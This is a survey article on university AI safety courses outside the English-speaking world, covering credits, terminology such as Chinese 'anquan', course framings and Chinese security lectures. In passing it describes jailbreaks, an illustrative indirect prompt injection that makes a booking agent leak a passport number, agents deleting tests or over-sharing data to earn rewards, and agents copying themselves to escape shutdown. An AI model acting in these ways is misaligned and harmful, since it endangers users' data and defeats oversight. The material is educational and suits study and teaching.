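# AI safety teaching at universities outside the English-speaking world

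## What an AI safety course is and how its content can be known

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. A typical task is testing a chatbot before release to see whether it would help a user make a nerve agent. Universities began teaching AI safety as a separate course in the late 2010s, but few did so until about 2023. The best-documented courses are in the United States and Canada, but universities in China, continental Europe, India, Latin America and elsewhere now also teach the subject, in several languages and under various names.

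AI safety overlaps with two neighbouring subjects. AI security protects AI systems, their data and their users against attackers. Responsible AI focuses on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in systems already in use. The boundaries are not firm. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) separates safety education from AI ethics, whereas *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) counts safety as one topic within ethics. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A lecture on tricking a chatbot could therefore be part of a safety, security or ethics course, depending on who plans the curriculum.

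### The basic concepts

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. For example, if a programmer tells a coding agent to make a failing set of tests pass and the agent deletes the tests, it has followed the instruction but defeated its purpose. Alignment researchers try to prevent such failures.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard first tool for doing so, and technical courses cover it early. Harvard's *CS 2881R* covers it in the second lecture (Barak, 2025), and the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a University of Toronto graduate course, covers it in the third week. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick. Further training then makes the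 chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters keep choosing medical answers that admit doubt, the chatbot learns to admit doubt. It will also learn to flatter if the raters reward flattery, which is one reason why courses go on to other methods.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. A model may refuse to explain how to steal a car, but do so when asked to write the explanation as dialogue in a crime novel. In Barak's syllabus, one team of students builds a collection of jailbreaks, while another compares a model's responses at different levels of reasoning effort.

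Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output. One simple technique is the linear probe. A researcher records the numbers inside a model while it reads true and false sentences, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the two using only those numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the model's internal state carries some information about which sentences are true, regardless of what the model answers.

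Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue over whether a very long computer program contains a flaw. A human judge could not read the whole program, but may be able to decide who is right about the one line on which the two sides end up disagreeing. Researchers do not yet know whether the honest side reliably wins.

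Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would happen, for example, if an agent copied itself to other computers, because switching off the original would not stop the copies. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, includes a simplified version of the problem called the off-switch game, a mathematical model in which a machine chooses whether to let a person turn it off.

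### Types of course, and what a credit is worth

A credit course counts towards a degree. The university grades the student's work and records the result on a transcript. This record distinguishes taking the course for credit from only attending its lectures. Stanford warns people who audit CS120, its introductory AI safety course, that they will have no official record of attendance.

Much AI safety teaching takes place within courses on other subjects, so a university that "teaches AI safety" may offer only a single session on it. Mittal and colleagues searched 3,395 syllabuses from India's top 100 engineering institutions and found 75 with substantial AI ethics content. About 60% of those 75 gave it one session, and another 20% gave it two. Only 7%, or about five courses, covered AI ethics throughout. Topics that the researchers classed as AI safety and robustness appeared in 12 of the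 75 (16%), or roughly one in every 280 syllabuses searched.

Short intensive courses cover their material in days or weeks. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) describes one at Oxford that ran over five days in October, with three hours of lectures on each of four mornings. Tan and colleagues built a course at a science and engineering university in Japan that fits a 14-week semester into seven weekly blocks of three and a half hours. Students who score above 60% earn credit for it.

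A bootcamp consists of full days of practical work, mostly programming, usually outside any degree. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* spreads a similar format over 14 Saturdays, from nine to five, using exercises from ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. It is free and requires no particular degree. Reading groups involve much less work, and the eight-week summer programme in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by a student group at MIT, sets none between meetings. Some of these programmes award certificates, which may reflect real work and are easy to mistake for credit, but do not by themselves count towards a degree. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a page for courses that use a French-made online textbook, lists the common requirements for a certificate as attendance at 80% of sessions, reading and discussion, and a final project or equivalent.

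Credits measure workload. Under the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS), a full year of study is 60 credits, and each credit represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including reading, exercises and exam preparation. *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) lists the University of Tübingen's course at six credits, so it should take a student 150 to 180 hours. American students normally take about 30 credits a year, which makes one US semester credit worth roughly two European ones. The three-credit alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described in *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026), is therefore about the same size as Tübingen's. Chinese and Indian universities generally tie a credit to timetabled hours, around 15 or 16 in a semester, and conversions from those systems are less exact.

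Class time is a poor guide to a course's workload or credit value. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) lists 24 hours of lectures, 12 of tutorials, 60 of reading, 24 of writing and 12 of work on a presentation for its AI safety course. The total of 132 hours would be worth about five European credits, though only 36 of those hours are in class. Someone who attended all 14 of the Montréal Saturdays would spend 112 hours there, including breaks, and earn no credits.

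### From a handful of courses to an unknown number

In autumn 2018, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught an early course on safety and control for artificial general intelligence at Berkeley. It appears in *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum. In early 2024, the instructor of a graduate alignment course at the University of Toronto estimated that this was about the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and that all but one of the others had started in the previous six months. This was one person's estimate, and it depends on what counts as "major" and "regular". The instructor could also easily have missed courses taught in Chinese or Spanish.

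That count is now out of date. Harvard's first AI safety course ran in autumn 2025, according to its head teaching assistant in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. In 2026 the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of California, Santa Barbara each scheduled a course called AI Alignment, Tübingen scheduled one called AI Safety, and Toronto offered its course for mathematicians. These four 2026 courses, found without a systematic search, nearly match the Toronto instructor's total for all years up to early 2024.

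Nobody seems to have counted the rest. Tan and colleagues come closest, with a scan of course pages from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and a few Japanese universities, but they call it "illustrative rather than exhaustive". They found that the university courses they looked at share a pattern of some grounding in how models work, then safety concepts, then practice in designing tests and analysing failures. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) maps 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors, but it does not count individual safety courses within a degree. On the most recent trend, Geller's news article *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (2026) reports new classes and certificates all over the United States. Its subheading refers to surging student interest in AI safety, but the programmes it describes teach AI security, so it is weak evidence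 about safety courses in the narrower sense. Courses on AI safety or alignment no longer seem rare at North American research universities. Elsewhere, one has to look country by country.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Finding out what a course teaches is harder than finding out that it exists, and titles help very little. The catalogue entry for UCSB's *AI Alignment* (2026) gives an instructor, a time and a room. Niekum's course has the same title and covers machine learning methods for bringing an agent's objectives into line with human values. Roth's alignment course opens by treating RLHF as a problem in voting theory, because there may be no consistent way to combine people's conflicting preferences into one goal for the machine. The mathematics in these two courses may overlap little. The word "safety" covers an even wider range of subjects. Stanford's list of AI safety courses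 includes robot autonomy, feedback control and state estimation (working out a system's position or condition from noisy measurements). It is reasonable to call these safety, since a self-driving car that misjudges its position is dangerous, but they have little to do with jailbreaks or scalable oversight.

A syllabus is much better evidence, because it lists topics, readings and often assignments, but it is still a plan. Barak's is unusually detailed, with dated sessions, named guest lecturers and long reading lists for several weeks, yet a number of the later experiments are listed as "to be determined". The entry for 13 November is titled "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", but the topics beneath it are regulation, standards and audits. Perhaps the session changed and the page was only partly updated, or not updated at all. A reader cannot tell from the syllabus alone which of the two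 subjects the students heard about. Other pages are more explicitly provisional. The Toronto mathematics course page includes a notice that the weekly contents may change, and an early version of the Tübingen page includes one that more details will follow.

Even careful readers of syllabuses can describe the same course inconsistently. Tan and colleagues write that Princeton's AI safety seminar includes coding projects that replicate or extend technical papers. In their summary table, however, they list readings, presentations and a final talk for the seminar, and rate its technical practice as "limited".

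Slides and recordings are a closer record of the teaching than a syllabus is, because they show how long a lecturer spent on a topic and at what level. However, Barak warned that the fixed camera might miss whiteboard work and discussion, and that outside speakers could ask not to appear. Slides also do not show whether any of the material was examinable.

The best evidence of a course's status is the decision by which a university council or similar body formally adopts the course and attaches credits to it. Such a decision can settle whether students earn credit and from what date, so it is useful for checking claims such as the French claim to the first accredited AI safety course in the European Union. It is nearly useless as evidence of content, since a council may approve a course based on a title and a paragraph.

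Enrolment figures measure reach only if it is clear what they count. The end-of-term evaluation from Harvard (2025) gives a definite figure of 65 students on the course. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* gives a much larger one, over 1,000 students "directly reached" across universities and other programmes, but this is the organisers' own number and it combines different kinds of teaching. The organisers also give a figure of 7,300 independent readers a year, projected from web traffic.

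Student surveys, usually published alongside enrolment figures, deserve some suspicion. At Harvard, 44 of the 65 students responded, and only 35 rated the course overall, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. In Japan, 19 of 35 students answered the questionnaire. Eleven said they had fully achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design of the Japanese course is feasible and effective. It is feasible, but its effectiveness is harder to establish from the answers of just over half the class, with no test of what the students knew before and after.

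Exam results would better show what students can do, rather than how they feel about it, but a pass rate means little without the questions and the marking scheme. In the Japanese course, attendance counts for 20% of the marks and team presentations and a team report make up the other 80%, so a student who attends every class can pass with just over half of the team marks. The HKU course has no final exam and divides the marks among six pieces of coursework, including a reflective journal and a design proposal. A pass in either course shows something quite different from a pass in a supervised written exam.

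All of this evidence favours courses whose instructors are well known, write in English and put their materials on open websites. A few such courses recur in lists of AI safety teaching. The university courses in *Self-study*, a directory of AI safety curricula, are Harvard's and Stanford's. The Toronto mathematics course points its students to lecture notes from Harvard, Cornell and Toronto, and the commenters in *Call for suggestions*, an online request for ideas for an AI safety course, mention Princeton, Toronto and Stanford. A lecturer who teaches in Portuguese and keeps the slides behind a university login may teach the same material to twice as many students, but an outsider would find no record of the course.

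Mittal and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data. When a university's website had no syllabus, they searched the personal pages of its AI specialists, and if they found nothing there, they left the course out. They warn that their sample probably leans towards instructors who are comfortable publishing their materials. They found substantial AI ethics content in 2.21% of syllabuses, but this is a share of those that Indian institutions and lecturers had put online by June 2025. The share among all the courses they teach could be higher or lower.

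## One word for safety and security, and three ways to frame a course

Sometimes an outsider can find only a course's title, and translating it into English is harder than it looks. English-speaking engineers distinguish safety from security. Brakes that fail on a wet road are a safety problem, while a thief who unlocks the car by radio is a security problem. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Chinese *anquan* (安全) each cover both.

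### The words in each language

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, writes that the Chinese terms for AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity all share the root *anquan*. "Security-informed safety", the practice of counting attacks among the possible causes of an accident, comes out as something like "safety-informed safety". Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, complains that writers have to explain the difference between safety and security each time, so it never becomes established in titles, keywords or course modules. Zhao does not think that Chinese researchers are unaware of it, and at least one Chinese lecture defines the two terms side by side.

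Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and premises, to mean security, and keeping *anquan* for safety. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, while new papers, textbooks and courses could give both terms. Zhao concedes that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term and that established usage is the strongest objection. For now, a course called 人工智能安全 could be either "AI safety" or "AI security".

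The European words cause the same trouble. The thesaurus of Eionet, a European environmental network, translates "safety measure" as *Sicherheitsmaßnahme*, *medida de seguridad* and *medidas de segurança*. The dictionary page *"security" meaning in English* gives *Sicherheit*, *seguridad* and *segurança* for "security". German engineers often avoid this problem by using the English words. Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute, describes its work on its *Sicherheit* page as connecting "Safety" with "Security". But borrowing the words does not settle what they mean. After a debate at the German Informatics Society's 2003 conference, a participant wrote in *GI: Safety – security*, a mailing-list message, that the safety and security communities had each long agreed on definitions. Each community's definition assigned the other a focus that the other did not recognise as its own.

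Spanish has the same overlap, as does Russian, according to the paper *Safety Versus Security*. In an online glossary entry, *HSSE Heath, Safety, Security and Enviroment*, Soldati (2006) gives one translators' workaround, which is to use *seguridad* for security and *prevención de accidentes* (accident prevention) for safety. This suits a factory better than it suits alignment, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal has not had an accident in the ordinary sense.

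French does have two words, but their meanings swap between industries. In aviation, *sûreté* means protection against malicious acts and *sécurité* means measures to prevent or deal with incidents, according to the entries *sûreté aérienne* and *sécurité aérienne* from Quebec's language office (OQLF). In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means safety. FranceTerme, the official French terminology list, uses *analyse de sûreté* for a technical review of a plant's safety provisions. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024), a French nuclear information sheet, traces both words to the same original meaning and attributes the later differences to company cultures. A French course title with either word in it therefore needs checking against the syllabus to see which meaning applies.

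### How translators cope

Anyone who reads Chinese AI policy in English relies on the translator's choice of "safety," "security" or both. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous and picks one word where the context makes the meaning clear. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses the double form even in titles, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The double form avoids guessing, but it leaves the reader to work out which risk the original author meant.

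Other translators choose one word or the other. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper uses "security" throughout its opening, even where the text mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. For China's national standard for generative AI services, the Chinese issuers' own English title has "security requirements", but *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "safety requirements". A translator's note explains that the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is reasonable but not obvious, because the standard also requires developers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and its list of risks starts with political content, which fits neither English word. In CSET's translation of the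 draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), three neighbouring headings read "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety", where "safety" and "security" almost certainly translate the same Chinese word.

Official English names can differ from the Chinese in other ways too. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) puts development before *anquan* and has "research network" instead of "association".

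English has separate words for safety and security, but researchers who use them still disagree about how the two relate. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that some researchers treat security problems as part of AI safety, while others treat AI safety as part of AI security. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

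### Three framings

Because the words are unreliable, it helps to ask what problem a course is meant to solve. A framing is the idea of that problem that a teacher organises the course around. Three framings are common.

| Framing | The problem | Home discipline | Typical topics | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone attacks the system | Computer security | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, stolen models, jailbreaks | The defence holds against an attacker who knows how it works |
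| Responsibility | The system treats people unfairly or opaquely | Ethics, law and social science, with the branch of machine learning that studies fairness | Bias, privacy, explanations, audits | Errors do not fall mainly on one group, and the people affected can get an explanation and a remedy |
| Alignment | The system pursues something nobody intended | Machine learning, with some philosophy | RLHF, interpretability, scalable oversight, loss of control | The system does what people intended, including in new situations, and people can still correct it |

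An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels. Poisoning means planting bad examples in the data a model learns from.

The usual English distinction between safety and security would not separate these framings. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. By that definition, a biased hiring model and a model with the wrong goal are both safety problems, but the people who study them mostly come from different departments, read different papers and would set different exams.

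The last column of the table matters most for teaching, because it determines what a student has to be able to do. Qi and colleagues explain that security specialists distrust averages because a fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses can occur every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of sampled model outputs to be free of its listed risks. Such a pass rate helps estimate how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, but an attacker will deliberately look for the failures.

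In a responsibility course, success depends partly on people outside the system. For example, a bank can publish accurate error rates for its loan model and still have no one to hear appeals. Success in alignment is the hardest to verify, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if it can detect that it is being tested.

### A leaked passport number

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Lisbon. The agent has the traveller's passport number because some hotels ask for it. While comparing prices, it opens a web page containing an instruction hidden from human visitors. The agent follows the instruction and sends the passport number to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page's text through the same channel and does not reliably tell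 them apart.

A security class would start with the attacker. Students would ask who could put text on that page and what they could gain. They would also ask why the agent could send data to an address it had never used before, and why it had the passport number while it was still comparing prices. They might propose that the agent ask the traveller before releasing any identity document, then try to defeat their own proposal. They could do all of this well without asking whether the traveller had agreed to let the agent store the number.

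A responsibility class would begin there. Students would ask what the traveller was told, whether anyone will report the leak, and whether the agent's developer, the booking company or the owner of the page must pay for a new passport. They might also ask who bears the risk. Travellers who need visas hand over their documents more often, so such a leak would probably affect them more. Answering these questions would not prevent the next attack, because an agent with an exemplary consent form and perfect records can still leak a passport number.

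An alignment class would ask why the agent treated a stranger's sentence as an order. Its developers may have rewarded it for following instructions and seldom shown it any that it should ignore. The class would also ask whether the agent would have noticed that sending the number did nothing for the booking, and whether it would have told the traveller afterwards. A class that tested the agent only on web pages without such planted instructions might find nothing wrong with it.

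The case fits the alignment framing badly because the attacker intended the result. In a clearer example with no attacker, the agent earns a reward for each completed booking, learns that hotels hold rooms more readily for guests who have sent identification, and sends the passport number to 12 hotels to secure one room. The security questions about attackers don't apply here, although a limit on what the agent may send would still help.

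Lin and colleagues put prompt injection under security, but add that badly chosen objectives can make a model too trusting and therefore easier to manipulate. Qi and colleagues divide such cases by stage, treating the initial breach as a security failure and the resulting harm to the user as a safety failure. Both accounts imply that a student taught only one framing will see only part of what went wrong.

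Robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs are unusual, belongs to all three framings. A self-driving car may misread a stop sign because of snow, which is an ordinary reliability problem, or because someone has stuck tape on it, which is an attack. The same training can help with both. Qi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already broken still made the model better at handling ordinary distortions. If the car detects wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, its lack of robustness is also unfair. Alignment researchers worry about another robustness failure, in which a system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but turns out to have a goal its developers didn't intend.

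Interpretability is also a shared topic, since the same tools may help to explain a refused loan or to look for signs of deception. Privacy is taught in security courses, which cover how attackers extract personal data from a trained model, and in responsibility courses, which cover whether the developer should have had the data at all.

### Broad labels and narrow ones

The case against covering all of this in one course under a single name is that a broad label hides the most severe risks. A lecturer with 14 weeks and 30 possible topics will tend to choose the ones that are easy to teach, mark and justify to a dean. Loss of control is easy to drop without changing the course title.

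China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, is a useful test of broad labels outside the classroom. It lists nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that it is unclear how the Communist Party ranks them. So far, control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that foreign readers who see the words "AI safety" in a Chinese pledge may imagine an agreement that does not exist. Both points support the case for narrow labels. But the broad label also left room for additions, and Sheehan and Singer found that the second version of the framework went further than the first, from a year earlier, on weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

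A Chinese testing programme provides weaker evidence than it first appears to. In April 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, launched a benchmark that included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and Ding took this as a sign that the scope was shrinking. But Ding had missed detailed tests of 15 coding models, two of which CAICT rated high-risk, and withdrew the claim in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The programme was broader than it had looked, though tests of coding models can't replace tests of power-seeking.

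The nearest evidence about classrooms is Mittal and colleagues' survey of Indian syllabuses, in which few of the AI ethics courses touched on safety. One would expect this if broad labels crowd out particular subjects, but the lecturers who left safety out might not have taught it under any label, so the survey does not show that narrower labels would have done better.

Narrow labels can also cause omissions. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security, while the officials writing the rules understand safety narrowly and leave security out. The omission comes from the two groups' different definitions, and either group could prevent it by spelling out what it meant.

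Defenders of a single course mainly argue that the framings share methods and that AI is already harming people. Under every framing, they say, students need to know how models learn, how to design a test and how to search for failures. Sheehan reports the view that attention to speculative catastrophes distracts from biased sentencing algorithms and AI-driven targeting of weapons. A course that covers those harms is less open to that criticism.

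The argument from shared methods works well for the first few weeks of a course but is weaker after that. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary bookings would give a fair estimate of how often the travel agent makes mistakes, but little information about a skilled attacker and none about who compensates the traveller. Zhao makes a similar point about engineering by comparing it to medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined but doctors still need separate words for them. The argument from present harms justifies including bias and privacy, but not leaving out alignment. An agent that sends out passport numbers because its training rewarded completed bookings is doing harm now, with no attacker or superhuman ability involved.

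The broad label seems defensible for an introductory course, as long as the syllabus gives each framing its own sessions and some of the marks. A course called "AI safety" that has only one lecture on alignment and no assessed work on it is in practice a security or responsibility course, whatever language its title is in.

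## Attack and defence: AI safety in Chinese security and computing courses

Some Chinese universities teach AI safety as a branch of information security. Zhejiang University in Hangzhou has the fullest public record, with slides for three successive years. Its course Internet of Things Security covers connected devices such as cameras, cars and voice assistants, and includes the unit "AI安全" (*AI anquan*). The lecturer, Ji Xiaoyu, works in USSLab, a security laboratory in the university's College of Electrical Engineering, which helps explain why so many of the examples involve sensors.

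### Three attacks on a digit reader

Ji (冀), in *人工智能安全* ("AI Security", 2024), spends about 14 slides on how machine learning works, then introduces three attacks by asking questions about a program that reads handwritten digits. Could someone have labelled an 8 as a 6 in the training data (data poisoning)? Could an 8 with added noise be read as a 6 (adversarial examples)? Could someone work out the model's parameters, or even its training data, by querying it repeatedly (what Ji calls reverse engineering)? A summary slide marked "important" compares the three attacks roughly as follows.

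| | Data poisoning | Adversarial example | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During training | When the model is in use | When the model is in use |
| What the attacker needs | A way to alter the training data | Some or all of the model's details | Only the model's answers |
| What it damages | Integrity and availability | Availability | Confidentiality |

The traditional goals of information security are confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping the system running). They fit AI imperfectly. A classifier that labels an 8 as a 6 is still running, so one could just as well call an adversarial example a failure of integrity as a failure of availability.

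The exam covers this comparison. In *物联网安全复习大纲* ("Revision Outline for Internet of Things Security"), Ji (2025) tells students to know how the attacks differ in stage, aim and required knowledge, and how they relate to one another. Students also need to know what a large language model is and what threatens it. AI is one of 12 main topics in the outline, alongside cryptography, chips and voice recognition. The exam lasts two hours, and students may bring one sheet of A4 notes. Questions include multiple choice, calculation, and analysis of protocols and programs.

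### Working out an adversarial example

During training, gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a number measuring how wrong the model is. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, leaves the parameters alone and changes the input, in the direction that raises the loss:

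x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative, and ε sets the step size, so no pixel changes by more than ε.

A toy image has four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), and a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2). The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results, labelling the image 8 if the total is positive and 6 if it is negative. Here the total is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels the image 8. To raise the loss, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, each by ε = 0.05. The image becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65),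 the total falls to 0.9 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.3 = −0.1, and the classifier labels the image 6.

The more pixels an image has, the less each one needs to change, because the effects add up. Suppose an image has 784 pixels (28 by 28) and every weight has a size of 0.1. Changing each pixel by just 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the total by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.784. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.028, since most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker. Deep networks are not linear, but over such small changes they often behave enough like linear models for the method to work.

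The attacker needs the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. Without them, the attacker can query the model, train a copy on its outputs and attack the copy, hoping that the altered image also fools the original. Ji warns on the slide that this does not always work and asks students why.

The main defence in the slides is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. Ji also covers defences against the other attacks and explains the weaknesses of these defences. Filtering suspicious examples out of a training set lowers accuracy even when nobody has poisoned the data, and an attacker who knows about the filter can make poisoned examples look ordinary. Hiding a model's confidence scores makes the model harder to copy but does not prevent copying.

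### From chatbots to robots

Ji's 2025 version has the same 109 slides as the 2024 one, with small differences in wording and labels. Both include a long section on large language models, covering poisoned data, prompt injection and jailbreaks, and a single slide on attacks against robots.

Ji's 2026 version has 121 slides. Of the 12 additions, two extend the material on cameras, which an attacker can confuse by disturbing their image stabilisers with sound. The other ten are about robots controlled by large models. In one experiment, a robot is meant to pick up a carrot, but a printed patch of 57 by 43 centimetres makes it pick up a knife. In another, electromagnetic interference disrupts the touch sensors in a robot hand, and an antique vase gets broken. A third attack rewords a spoken command to prolong the robot's reasoning and keep it turning in circles. All four papers cited in the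 new block list Ji as an author.

The unit has therefore grown towards the laboratory's own research, while some of the older material is out of date. The 2026 slides still use ChatGPT's failure to locate a Hangzhou street that got its name in 2021 to show how one might tell whether particular data was in a model's training set.

Alignment appears briefly in all three years as the last stage of training a language model, when developers fit the model to human preferences and values. The slides mention the reward model but not how a chatbot might learn to exploit it. Their text contains nothing about loss of control, and it mentions the destruction of humanity only as a subject that a jailbroken chatbot will write about.

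### Other security teaching

Xi'an Jiaotong University has an undergraduate course called 人工智能安全与对抗, roughly "AI Security and Adversarial Methods". Lin (蔺, 2025) lists it for spring 2026 and also led it in spring 2025. The listings give the course's name, leader, term and level, but no topics or assessment. The last word of the title, *duikang* (对抗), means "confrontation" and is also the word for "adversarial" in "adversarial example". Lin's other courses are on data security and on network and information security, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Teaching Information*. The course therefore probably approaches AI safety as a security subject, but whether it also covers alignment is unknown.

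A second course from Zhejiang's USSLab, *Wireless Networks Security and Privacy* (2026), has one lecture on AI security, on the same afternoon as one on information security and privacy. Each student also gives a ten-minute talk on a research paper, and the lecturer suggests 39 papers. Many are about making robots more capable rather than more secure, but one examines how far ahead language models plan internally, so a student could choose an interpretability topic.

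Students can also practise these attacks and defences outside class. 大学生人工智能安全竞赛 (2026), the guide to a student AI security contest hosted on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, lists scenarios set in industries such as finance, electricity and medicine, including backdoors, data poisoning, theft of private data and copyright protection. Much of this overlaps with the Zhejiang unit. There is also a Chinese textbook for attack-centred teaching, from Fudan University.

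### A lecture on large-model safety

Computing courses in other fields cover some of the same material. Wang, Zi and Liu (王, 资 and 刘, 2026) cover it in one lecture, *大模型安全* ("Large-Model Safety"), the fifteenth in a spring 2026 course on natural language processing. Wang, the lecturer, is a professor at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, according to Wang's website, which is linked from the institute's staff page, *王石* (2016). The slides don't identify the host university or the students' level, but they include thanks to two courses at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, so that university is a plausible host.

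In the course's opening lecture, *绪论* ("Introduction"), Wang, Zi and Liu (2026) assign half the marks to five pieces of coursework, including reports on papers and programming experiments, and half to a final exam. They do not say how much of the coursework or exam is about safety.

The safety lecture opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping calling for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe, fair and orderly way. It then covers the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, fraudulent text messages and Asimov's three laws of robotics. One slide gives Anthropic's aims for its models (helpful, honest and harmless) and a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that building safe superintelligence is the most important technical problem of our time. Later slides do not discuss superintelligence.

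*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the lecture prints the English words to distinguish them. It defines safety as stopping the model from harming others, and security as stopping others from harming the model. The slide's list under safety is narrower than that definition. It covers dangerous, biased or illegal output but leaves out harmful actions, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The definition above both terms is mostly about attack, misuse, manipulation and leaks, so the lecture's overall framing is still security.

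Wang and colleagues divide the risks into intrinsic ones, which arise from a model's design and training data, and derived ones, which appear when people use the model. They class hallucination, bias, privacy leaks and jailbreaks as intrinsic, and misuse of generated content and the behaviour of agents as derived. The English label for the derived group is "Emergent", which could mislead readers who know the word from research on abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. In *Security Analysis of Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a research talk from Xi'an Jiaotong, Zhengyu Zhao (2024) similarly speaks of AI's "own and derived" problems.

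Semantic entropy is one method for detecting hallucinations. A researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, ln 2 (about 0.69) if they split evenly between two meanings, and ln 10 (about 2.3) if each has a different meaning. A high value suggests a hallucination. The method detects only inconsistency, so a model that gives the same false answer ten times will pass.

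### Testing a text for a watermark

The part on generated content covers how to tell whether a language model wrote a text. One method is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer adds to the text. This is useful in China, where rules require providers to label AI-generated content. The lecture's main example comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which won an outstanding paper award at the ICML machine learning conference in 2023.

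Before the model picks each word, a program randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probability of the green words, so the model chooses them more often but can still use a red word when no green word fits. In the original design, the previous word determines the split, so anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists later, while an ordinary reader sees nothing unusual in the text.

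To test a text, the detector counts the green words. Wang and colleagues describe the test in words, as a check on whether the count is far from the average. As a formula, it is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words tested, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Strictly, the program counts tokens, which may be parts of words. The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation.

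Suppose a text has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green for each word, and 130 of the words are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. So z = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts of that length would score so high, so a watermark is a much better explanation than chance.

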